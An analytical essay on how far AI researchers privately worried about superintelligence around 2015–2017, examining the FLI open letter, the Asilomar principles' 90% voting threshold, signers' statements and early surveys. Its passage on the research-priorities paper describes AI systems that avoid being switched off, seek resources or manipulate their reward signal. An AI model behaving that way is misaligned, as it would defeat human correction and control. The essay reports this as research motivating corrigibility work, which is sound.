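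The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" starts from some researchers' ambition to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It does not estimate when this will happen. It argues that few people would confidently call the chance negligible, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. It also argues that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

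"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then applies the same four headings to more powerful systems. Under verification, it considers how to prove anything about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is accurate. Under validity, it warns that a very capable system that learns from rewards may manipulate the reward signal. Under security, it suggests "containers" for systems that might otherwise do harm.

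*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* argues in its section on control that people could lose control of an AI system. If a system picks whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding interruption is a natural subgoal, because it cannot finish the task once somebody has switched it off. The paper says such a system "would rationally avoid" being deactivated or repurposed. Acquiring resources is another natural subgoal, since resources help with most tasks. The paper therefore recommends work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. Much of this thinking came from Bostrom and MIRI, and the references include at least six of MIRI's technical reports.

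"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses superintelligence mostly by quoting other people. It quotes the 2009 AAAI panel, which the letter also cites, on its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. It also quotes a passage that Horvitz wrote for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. The passage describes the concern that people could one day lose control to superintelligences that threaten humanity, and asks whether such outcomes are possible and what research would help. Horvitz was a former president of AAAI, so a cautious reader could hardly dismiss the question as the work of cranks. But he left open whether such outcomes were possible, and the paper adds that new research could "extend or critique" what MIRI had begun.

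### Whether signers endorsed the attachment

A researcher who endorsed all of this accepted far more than the letter contains. The *AI Magazine* version of the Future of Life Institute document later implied that the signers had done so, saying that people had signed the letter "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

The letter is less demanding. Signers recommend the general kind of research that can help to maximise the benefits of AI, and the letter offers the attachment as a source of "many examples". Similarly, a doctor who signs an appeal for more cancer research with a list of promising projects attached has not vouched for every project, though readers may fairly assume that the doctor considered none of them quackery.

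Read strictly, the sentence commits signers to the view that the examples can help. But a researcher could think it helpful to study an intelligence explosion because the study might show there was nothing to fear.

The paper's description also appeared almost a year after the first signatures, by which time the text had changed. The *AI Magazine* version adds a passage contesting the label "anti-AI". People who signed in January could not have endorsed that passage. It is also unclear how many signers opened the attachment.

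Some signers certainly knew the attached paper well. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges feedback from Dietterich, Hassabis, Horvitz, Kaelbling, Selman and others, and all five people named here signed the letter. They presumably knew that the paper covered superintelligence and did not mind signing a letter that came with it. For most of the other signers, it is safer to assume agreement only with the letter's 400 words.

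### How FLI made the Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the second conference as the next step after the 2015 open letters. This time FLI consulted a large group about the wording before settling it. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the aim was to identify the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist".

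The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlaps. Before the meeting they surveyed attendees and revised the list substantially in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some and proposed several new ones. Where they disagreed about wording, they sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* called most of the candidates "generic platitudes", though some tables fought over them fiercely. Finally, FLI surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

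A 90% threshold lets any group larger than a tenth of the voters block a principle. If 150 people voted, 16 would be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the participants feared loss of control and 60% did not. Wording that all of the worried people liked would still need the support of about 83% of the others, so "AI systems should be safe" would pass but "AI will probably escape human control this century" would not. The worried people would also block a principle that dismissed their fears as science fiction. Offering competing versions favors mild wording further, since participants can drop a phrase that one side dislikes and keep a version that nobody objects to.

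High support was therefore partly built in. The final list kept only the 23 principles on which nearly everyone agreed, so it is a mistake to cite the 90% figure as a discovery about the field. The rejected wordings, with the vote on each, would be much better evidence of what divided the participants, but FLI's account does not include them.

The effect of the threshold also depends on who is voting. If 90% of the participants had feared loss of control, they could have passed a stark warning over the others' objections. Most of the principles are mild, which suggests that either a sizeable minority at Asilomar would have rejected a stark warning or nobody proposed one.

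People who signed later had to accept or reject all 23 principles together. Someone who cared mainly about privacy or autonomous weapons could sign for the sake of one principle and tolerate the rest. Bill Hibbard, whose work on unintended AI behaviour appears in the priorities document, declined to sign. He had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the 2015 letter, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. He had no doubt that AI would profoundly alter human life, and he wanted a stronger text. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he objected that no principle required developers to disclose what advanced AI systems are for and how they work.

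### The mild principles and the stronger ones

Most of the principles are as easy to accept as the letter. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) agree that research should aim at beneficial intelligence, that researchers and policymakers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange", and that AI should benefit as many people as possible. The organisers welcomed some of the vagueness. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped run the meeting, told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, said participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were.

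Even a state legislature could support all 23 principles. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records a California resolution that did so. Alarm about AI was much more common by 2023, so the resolution is weaker evidence about 2017 than an immediate one would have been.

The last five principles, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", commit signers to more than the others do. Readers can judge how strong each commitment is by asking who could not honestly have signed it.

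| Principle | What signers accept | Who could not honestly sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Caution | Since there is no consensus, nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | Someone certain that machines will never match people |
| Importance | Advanced AI could change life on Earth profoundly, and deserves care and resources to match | Someone certain that AI will never amount to much |
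| Risks | Efforts to plan for and reduce AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must match their expected impact | Someone who would neglect a grave risk even if it were real |
| Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures must apply to AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could escalate rapidly | Someone who would leave such systems unsupervised |
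| Common Good | People should develop superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Someone who wants it for one country or company |

The strongest evidence that these principles committed signers to something is the principle on risks. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, and the 2015 letter doesn't mention them. The phrase "especially catastrophic or existential risks" also seems to presuppose that AI poses some. "Expected impact" usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean 7.5 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance would mean 7,500. Signers who took the principle literally would have had to support a very large effort unless they thought the chance was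 minuscule.

But under the same phrase, a sceptic who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero need make no effort to prevent one, and can sign with a clear conscience. Aguirre gave Gizmodo a similarly conditional explanation, saying that no current AI system was going to "go rogue" and that how seriously people take the risks has to depend on how capable AI is.

The principle on recursive self-improvement is conditional too, so signers could support it without believing that AI systems would ever improve themselves in this way. But people seldom regulate what they think is impossible, so supporting the principle suggests that they at least did not find the possibility absurd.

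The Capability Caution principle commits signers to slightly more than it seems to, because it rules out only confidence that AI will never reach some level. Signers can still be confident that AI will reach it soon. Weld, who signed, agreed with the principle as a scientist but disliked its hint of imminent danger.

Only the Common Good principle mentions superintelligence, and it concerns who should benefit. That concern applies even to a superintelligence under human control, such as one that a state uses against others. The word "catastrophic" is also broad enough to cover wars and terrorist attacks in which people use AI exactly as they intend. A researcher could sign all five of these principles while fearing only what people might do with the technology.

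The stronger principles did exclude two groups that the letter had not: researchers who were certain that AI would never match people, and researchers who found talk of existential risk too disreputable to put their names to. Only a few years after Krueger's labmates had thought him mad for raising the subject, at least 90% of a meeting that included LeCun, Ng and Etzioni accepted a sentence containing the words "existential risks". This is good evidence that researchers could now discuss the subject without embarrassment, at least in that company, but much weaker evidence that they were worried about it.

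### Criticism of the Asilomar process

Asilomar was already famous for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the idea that scientists should regulate themselves is more important to the meeting's legacy than its rules. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that FLI adopted this model along with its faults.

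They see the principles as a way of promoting longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, at the expense of addressing harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination. They object that the meeting was invitation-only and that FLI gave the public no chance to shape its agenda. They also argue that the process strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation, because wealthy people and companies with money at stake in AI took a leading part. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned that such self-regulation would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

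The charge of agenda-setting affects how to interpret the signatures. FLI wrote the first list, so it largely decided which subjects people would vote on, while the 90% threshold limited how strongly the principles could be worded. A participant could accept the sentence about superintelligence without thinking superintelligence was among the 23 most important issues to settle about AI. Blue and Hogan point out that FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems quoted the Importance principle and described the Asilomar principles as widely endorsed. Someone who had signed in 2017 because they cared about privacy therefore lent some support to a pause.

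Blue and Hogan's account is less reliable on the meeting itself. They describe a conference preoccupied with existential risks and doomsday speculation, but 18 of the 23 principles concern other things, including personal data and the use of AI by courts. Participants also added several principles of their own, so FLI did not control the whole agenda. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, several times the true figure. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the industry critics who were absent, but Conn lists her in the group photograph, along with Kate Crawford, another critic. The programme included speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. However, most of the critics Blue and Hogan name, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on Conn's list. Blue and Hogan are also right that the public had no say in the text.

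Aguirre told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted people from many backgrounds to take part, but also to rely on the expertise of developers, who know what the systems can do. Afterwards, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited readers to debate the principles online in *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. This only partly answers the complaint about public participation, because FLI had already settled the wording.

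The public's absence matters a great deal if the principles are meant to guide governments. It matters much less for finding out what AI researchers thought, because people outside the field would have far outnumbered them in a vote open to everyone. The bigger problem for that purpose is that FLI also chose the researchers.

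## What participants and signers said at the time

Researchers with very different beliefs could sign both texts, so what they said about themselves is useful evidence. Between 2015 and 2017, participants and signers talked to journalists, answered FLI's questions and wrote on their own websites. A few described a subject that people were afraid to discuss. Several of the most famous said they were not very worried about superhuman AI.

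### A subject people studied in secret

The most striking account of hidden concern comes from the 2017 Asilomar meeting. Scott Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that one of the best-received talks there was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor and later learned that the professor was also researching it in secret, for fear of everyone else.

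This is pluralistic ignorance in a group of two. If it was common, a lot of interest could have stayed hidden in laboratories where everyone thought they were alone. But unless the speaker was one of the pair, the story reached Alexander's readers at third hand. Alexander followed the meeting's rules and named nobody, so outsiders cannot check it. The story is also undated, and if the two were still hiding their interest in 2016, the 2015 letter had not done much to help them speak openly. A speaker who wants an audience to break a taboo will also pick the best example available, so we can infer little from this one about how many such pairs there were.

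The two hid an interest in research, which is not quite the same as worry. A computer scientist can be fascinated by the problem of controlling superhuman machines and still doubt that anyone will ever build one.

Alexander half-joked that the programme gave nervous guests an excuse to attend. The organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs. He imagined researchers telling their friends that they were going to hear about unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area. If the joke had some truth in it, showing an interest in superintelligence could still slightly hurt a researcher's reputation two years after the letter.

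Alexander thought the strategy worked. Researchers who had publicly doubted the danger heard prestigious people applauded for urging an end to the taboo, then heard colleagues talk about winning lucrative grants. He concluded that the meeting had created common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

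Alexander was describing a shared belief, which may have been mistaken, rather than knowledge. A sceptic at Asilomar could easily have gone home thinking that all the other sceptics had changed their minds, much as the Vassar students took their most outspoken classmates for typical. His blog post therefore contains both an account of hidden interest before the meeting and an explanation of how the meeting could have exaggerated agreement afterwards.

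Stuart Russell gave more direct testimony. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quoted in May 2015, he reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public "are privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. These were his own colleagues, so he was well placed to hear what they said in private. But he gave no names and did not say how long they had been thinking it. He also sat on the advisory boards of FLI and CSER, so colleagues knew what he wanted to hear. Some may have told him the issue deserved serious thought out of politeness, since saying so committed them to little.

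Russell himself had long been concerned. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he recalled that the first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, had a section called "What if we do succeed?". He included it because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success seemed too far away. His account matches what Krueger found in Montreal two decades later, and it suggests inattention rather than hidden fear. If Russell was right about both the 1990s and the private worries he heard about around 2015, those worries arose sometime in between.

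Scientists who admit under their own name to having felt embarrassed are harder to find, but Alexander found one in Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London. Davison wrote on his website that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years. He introduced this as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", to which he hoped he belonged. He had no obvious reason to invent the stigma, so this is better evidence of it than the story about the postdoc. Still, he published the view, and so did Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg's doctoral dissertation, written before the company existed, described a superintelligent machine as something close to absolute power and argued that careful preparation might avert disaster. His concern was real and came well before the letter, but it was not hidden, because he had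 already published it.

In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Nick Bostrom said other academics had stayed silent on the subject because they did not want to be confused with the "flaky, crackpot" types who had traditionally occupied it. That would explain why a worried researcher kept quiet, but it would equally explain why most researchers never looked at the arguments closely enough to become worried.

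### The mood in San Juan

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI by the summer of 2015, called the atmosphere at the Puerto Rico conference "electric". In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he had arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them.

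The objections he expected and the consensus he found concern different claims, so the consensus doesn't show that his colleagues had agreed with him all along, although this sounds that way. Plenty of AI researchers in 2015 would have disputed that superintelligence was a serious risk, but almost all of them, even those thinking only of self-driving cars, would have accepted that many challenges lay ahead. A "rapidly-formed" consensus also seems more likely to have come from persuasion, or from agreement on wording, than to have existed already.

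Soares had an interest in telling the story this way. He published it the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, and he told donors that their support had helped bring about a tipping point. MIRI had just received $300,000 of the money Musk gave to FLI. It had also written a series of papers for the conference, so its staff arrived prepared to persuade people. His surprise could still have been sincere. By his count, fewer than five people in the world had worked full-time on aligning AI with human interests a year earlier, and someone in so small a group would naturally expect a cool reception from the president of AAAI.

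Tegmark, who hosted the meeting, gave The New Yorker a more modest account. He said somebody had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights, but by the time Bostrom's session began, "people were ready to listen to each other". Tegmark also wanted the conference to look like a success, yet he claimed only that the guests were ready to listen. The joke about Valium makes sense only if the organisers expected real disagreement.

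Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, asked in his post for CRASSH why all this was happening now. He answered, without mentioning a taboo, that AI had suddenly started to work. Image recognition, speech recognition, robotics and autonomous vehicles had all improved quickly after years of slow progress, so effects on society that had seemed distant now seemed pressing. He listed unemployment, accidents involving self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. He thought human-level AI was decades away, possibly centuries, but wanted people to use that time to prepare.

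In the Cambridge text of the CRASSH post, human-level AI would be the most transformative invention in human history; in FLI's copy, it would be the most "transformative and potentially risky" one. Either Ó hÉigeartaigh reconsidered the wording or someone thought the extra words suited FLI's readers. The change is small, but it suggests that even people who worked on these risks professionally chose their words for an audience.

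Other researchers spoke of surprising progress. Russell told The New Yorker that almost every colleague he had asked could name advances they had not expected. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who signed the letter, said he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew. Mitchell did not say that this worried him. But if many researchers had recently revised their estimates in the same way, some of the concern in 2015 was new rather than previously hidden. Results, rather than arguments, would have persuaded these researchers, and could also have persuaded people who never went to San Juan, such as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio.

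### What the newspapers made of the letter

Many signers explained themselves only after a week of alarming coverage, and they were partly responding to it. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, wrote on the technology site CNET that the signers had pledged to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* presented the letter as a call for oversight, which the letter does not mention, though the article added that the signers wanted no ban on research. Even a fairly sober news report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), described them as urging action "to prevent dangers to society".

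Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, told Popular Science that the coverage alarmed her because it dealt almost entirely with superintelligence. FLI's own notice about the letter, by Galef, lists CNET and the BBC as sample coverage, next to Popular Science, which had attacked both. Listing the stories doesn't mean FLI endorsed them, but it gained publicity from the coverage Krakovna complained about, and Musk's pledge a few days later led to more of it.

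Signers also complained about the press coverage. Cecilia Tilli, who had signed in January, tried to set the record straight in a Slate article, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tilli, 2015), which collected headlines such as Live Science's "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn". Yet her own summary is much stronger than the letter. She understood it to say that AI research aims at systems that match or exceed people, that the field is advancing "very quickly", and that AI can be "extremely damaging". The letter mentions only steady progress and unspecified pitfalls.

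Two months later, Tilli remembered the mild text she had signed as a fairly serious warning. Other signers may also have thought they were signing a serious warning, in which case their signatures would be evidence of more worry than the wording implies. But this is only one case, and Tilli wrote after reading the headlines, which may have coloured her memory.

### What signers said worried them

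Bart Selman, one of the letter's contributors, told Popular Science that superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that pursue a broad goal in ways nobody anticipated. The magazine's example was a mortgage company whose software searches an applicant's data so deeply that it breaks privacy law.

The argument for fearing loss of control starts from the same fault. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the most convincing argument involved a machine extremely good at pursuing a goal that "isn't quite right". He cited Bostrom's example of a system that is told to make paper clips and turns the planet into a junkyard of them. Selman and Russell disagreed about whether such machines would ever become capable enough to threaten everyone.

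Selman gave technical reasons for doubting that AI would run away. Many problems grow exponentially harder as they get bigger, so adding computing power does not produce a proportional gain in ability. He suggested that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this better than newcomers did. He expected machines to reach human level at particular skills such as vision within 10 or 20 years, but thought there might be fundamental barriers to their becoming great programmers or mathematicians. AI systems have since become very good at both programming and mathematics, but Selman had a considered reason for being calm at the time. He wanted "a few people" to study runaway AI, much as a physicist might calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster.

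Three other signers said similar things in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science. Yann LeCun stressed that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, so there was no point in worrying about superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public, and that researchers had a duty to explain the difference between Hollywood and reality. Yoshua Bengio said people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it could put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers.

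An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation that he and many of his colleagues thought threatening AI was still some way off. He admitted that this was not much of a forecast, because researchers had been saying for the last 30 or 40 years that it would take another 30 or 40 years.

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute had another reason to sign. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence a serious threat to humanity and people like Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage of the risks "impugned" the field. By this account, Tegmark wanted researchers who weren't worried to sign, and he knew that some of them were signing partly to defend their profession. The signatures as a whole are therefore hard to read as evidence of hidden fear.

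Etzioni told The New Yorker that he had explored the question decades earlier in a brief paper and decided that it was too remote to think about productively. He said nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five or ten years, though most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen in a million. He accepted that he could be wrong about the pace and asked for evidence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes his other objection, that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, when a very smart computer need not have a will of its own. People who fear loss of control reply that a computer without a will of its own would still be dangerous if its goal were badly chosen.

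Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, which runs one of the field's main conferences, told New Scientist it was very important for everybody to know that AI researchers were "seriously thinking about these concerns and ethical issues". A scientist could have given this reason out of worry about AI or mainly out of concern for the field's reputation.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute published comments by nine signers of the Asilomar principles. Rossi chose the principle that the goals of highly autonomous systems should match human values, and called it the one closest to her heart. But she wanted to extend it to systems that work closely with people, including those where a person makes the final decision, which are quite different from a machine that nobody can stop.

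Dan Weld said the Capability Caution principle "bothers me" because he thought its hint of imminent danger distracted people from nearer and probably bigger problems. He was much more worried about lost jobs. He was also more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

Most of the other comments are also about what people might do with AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales feared an arms race in "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford did not want his work to end up in weapons. Bengio thought one of the greatest dangers was that people might use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, and that a more equal society would make this less likely. Guruduth Banavar of IBM talked about privacy.

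Only two of the nine came close to describing loss of control. Anca Dragan of Berkeley said that robots would not revolt but would "optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people had to specify the right thing. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that, as cryptographers do for the worst case. The count is rough because each person commented on a particular principle, and some of the principles have nothing to do with loss of control. Still, FLI selected the comments and had no reason to leave out the more worried ones.

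### Whether the calm was sincere

Someone who believes in latent concern could reply that the signers' reassurances to the press may themselves have been preference falsification. Bengio had practically listed the motives for it. If talk of danger drives away students and investors and might get somebody attacked, a worried researcher has good reason to tell a magazine that there is nothing to fear. LeCun had worried about hype since at least 2013, when he wrote, in a post quoted by Slate Star Codex, that it had already killed AI four times in five decades.

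But a motive for hiding a belief does not show that anyone held it. A worried researcher who wanted to protect the field would have reassured Popular Science, and so would an unworried one who was tired of Terminator pictures, so the interviews are weak evidence either way. And if people accept every alarmed statement as sincere but dismiss every calm one as concealment, no statement could ever count against latent concern.

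Weld made his sceptical remarks to FLI, for publication on its website next to a principle that its organisers had worked hard to get adopted. Anyone who wanted to please the hosts would not have mentioned being bothered, so his doubts were probably sincere. His interest in safety, which went back to the 1994 paper he wrote with Etzioni, was probably sincere too.

Some of these views predated the public panic. Etzioni had reached his conclusion decades before Musk and Hawking made headlines. Selman had helped to run AAAI's 2009 panel on the future of AI, and he told The New Yorker that the mood there had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". He therefore did not invent his calm in January 2015 for journalists. He may have grown a little more worried by that summer, when he became a research adviser to MIRI, but the role also fits his stated view that a few people should look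 into the question.

Longer answers are harder to fake than short ones, and harder for journalists to quote selectively. LeCun had dismissed questions about the singularity, a popular name for the moment when machines overtake people, as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was in wide use. He added that there was plenty of time. His answer doesn't suggest fear and is close to what the letter recommends, so his signing can be explained without assuming a hidden belief.

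Headlines similarly reported Eric Horvitz as saying there was nothing to fear, but in a longer radio interview he admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity and said the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Journalists who wanted a sceptic simplified his opinion about as badly as others had simplified the letter. Editors may have created some of the apparent gap between what researchers said in public and what they believed.

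Geoffrey Hinton is the closest example of a famous signer with a worry that neither the letter nor his signature revealed. Within a few months of signing, he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London, where a reporter for The New Yorker found him talking to Bostrom. Hinton did not expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070 and said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a force for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

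Up to this point, Hinton had expressed a fear of governments. The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He seemed about to say more when another scientist called everyone to drinks.

Hinton probably meant what he said, since he was working for Google and it made him look bad to admit that he was building something he expected tyrants to use. So at least one of the three most famous machine learning scientists on the list thought that people would probably be unable to control a machine smarter than themselves. But he placed the problem at least 55 years in the future, and the conversation does not show whether he already held this view when he signed. He was not hiding it very carefully, since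 he told a journalist at a reception, though a junior researcher might have been more guarded.

A worried signer may also have gone on with ordinary research because, like Hinton, they found the work too interesting to give up.

### How far apart the two camps were

In May 2015 Alexander tried to settle what prominent researchers thought by collecting their public statements. He was responding to the writer Ramez Naam, whose article for Marginal Revolution quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng to show that real AI researchers were not afraid. Etzioni and LeCun had signed the letter four months earlier, so they were being cited both as proof that experts dismissed the danger and as proof that experts took it seriously.

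For Slate Star Codex, Alexander looked for the most prestigious people in AI who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both, and listed twelve. Two, Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, were dead. The others included Russell, Legg, Davison, Sutton, Shanahan and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who called Russell's concerns reasonable.

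The list is a good answer to Naam's article because it shows that eminent researchers disagreed. It cannot show how common either view was, since Alexander chose people for holding one of them. It also cannot show hidden concern, since everyone on it had spoken publicly. If anything, it suggests that a well-established professor could talk about superintelligence and keep a good reputation, though that would have done little to reassure a graduate student. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help with the post, so the selection was not entirely neutral.

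Some of the twelve were not worried in the ordinary sense. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, expected machines to take over from people and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Sutton told the Puerto Rico conference that superintelligent machines "will not be under our control", that anyone who tried to enslave them would make them adversaries, and that people would inevitably matter less. He wanted social, legal and political arrangements to make this turn out well. A survey question about whether people will lose control of AI would put Moravec and Sutton in the same group as Yudkowsky, although the three men felt very differently about the prospect.

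Alexander concluded that believers and sceptics were not far apart, since both wanted some early research and no panic. They did not disagree systematically about dates, since Bostrom and MIRI's previous director, Luke Muehlhauser, expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did. They disagreed about when to start preparing. If AI improves gradually, people can deal with each problem as it appears, which was roughly Etzioni's position, but if its abilities could go from modest to overwhelming very quickly, people need answers beforehand.

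This makes the gap look smaller than it was. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and another at one in ten thousand (the numbers are invented). Both can support paying a few bright people to study it, because that costs almost nothing compared with even the smaller risk. They would disagree as soon as somebody proposed something expensive. The first step that the two camps agreed on in 2015 cost so little that it hardly tested their beliefs.

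Alexander had doubts about how much thought lay behind the agreement. He would have liked more evidence that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the possibility of a very rapid takeoff, or knew the technical work on it. This is a significant concession, because he was arguing that researchers took the risk seriously. People who had never understood the main argument for danger were unlikely to have been secretly worrying about it.

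The New Yorker's reporter found many researchers in the middle. A growing number suspected that deep questions lay ahead and might be worth addressing now, but most were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars, and the polarised atmosphere made it hard to take a middle position in public. Bostrom had as much reason as anyone to hope that researchers secretly agreed with him, but he did not talk as if they did. When the reporter asked him about this new interest in ethics, he was dismayed. He saw some use in building bridges to people who worked on these more immediate problems, but he feared that they would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

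## What surveys of AI researchers found

The letter's signers volunteered to appear on a public list. Survey organizers choose whom to ask, usually promise anonymity, and can ask about the danger directly, so survey answers are the closest equivalent to Kuran's secret ballot. But most of the researchers invited did not respond, and nearly all the surveys took place after the letter.

### A survey from before the letter

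Between November 2012 and May 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out and Musk and Hawking made headlines, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The questionnaire asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such AI would eventually exist and assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average answers differed a good deal between the groups.

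| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 60% | 13% | 8% |

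In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom report a chance of about one in three that things turn out bad or extremely bad, a figure that combines all four groups. More than two-thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended meetings that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited researchers, who are much more like the people whose names made the 2015 letter famous, put the chance at about one in five.

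The 8% for existential catastrophe is an average of 29 answers, so three people answering 75% could account for nearly all of it. The milder category, "on balance bad", could cover mass unemployment or a dictatorship that relies on AI. Respondents also had to assume that such AI would be built, so even someone who expected none for 500 years had to say how it would turn out.

Some of the most eminent people in the field thought in 2013 that AI might go very badly, before there was an open letter to sign. This is the best survey evidence for latent concern, but it rests on 29 people, who may not be typical. The invitation said that the answers would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers", which could have attracted some people and put off others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused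 to answer such a "biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and got three more answers. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their colleagues did, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Computer scientists had been willing to express similar worries, at least anonymously, four decades before the San Juan conference. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted in the early 1970s and published in *Nature*. He questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

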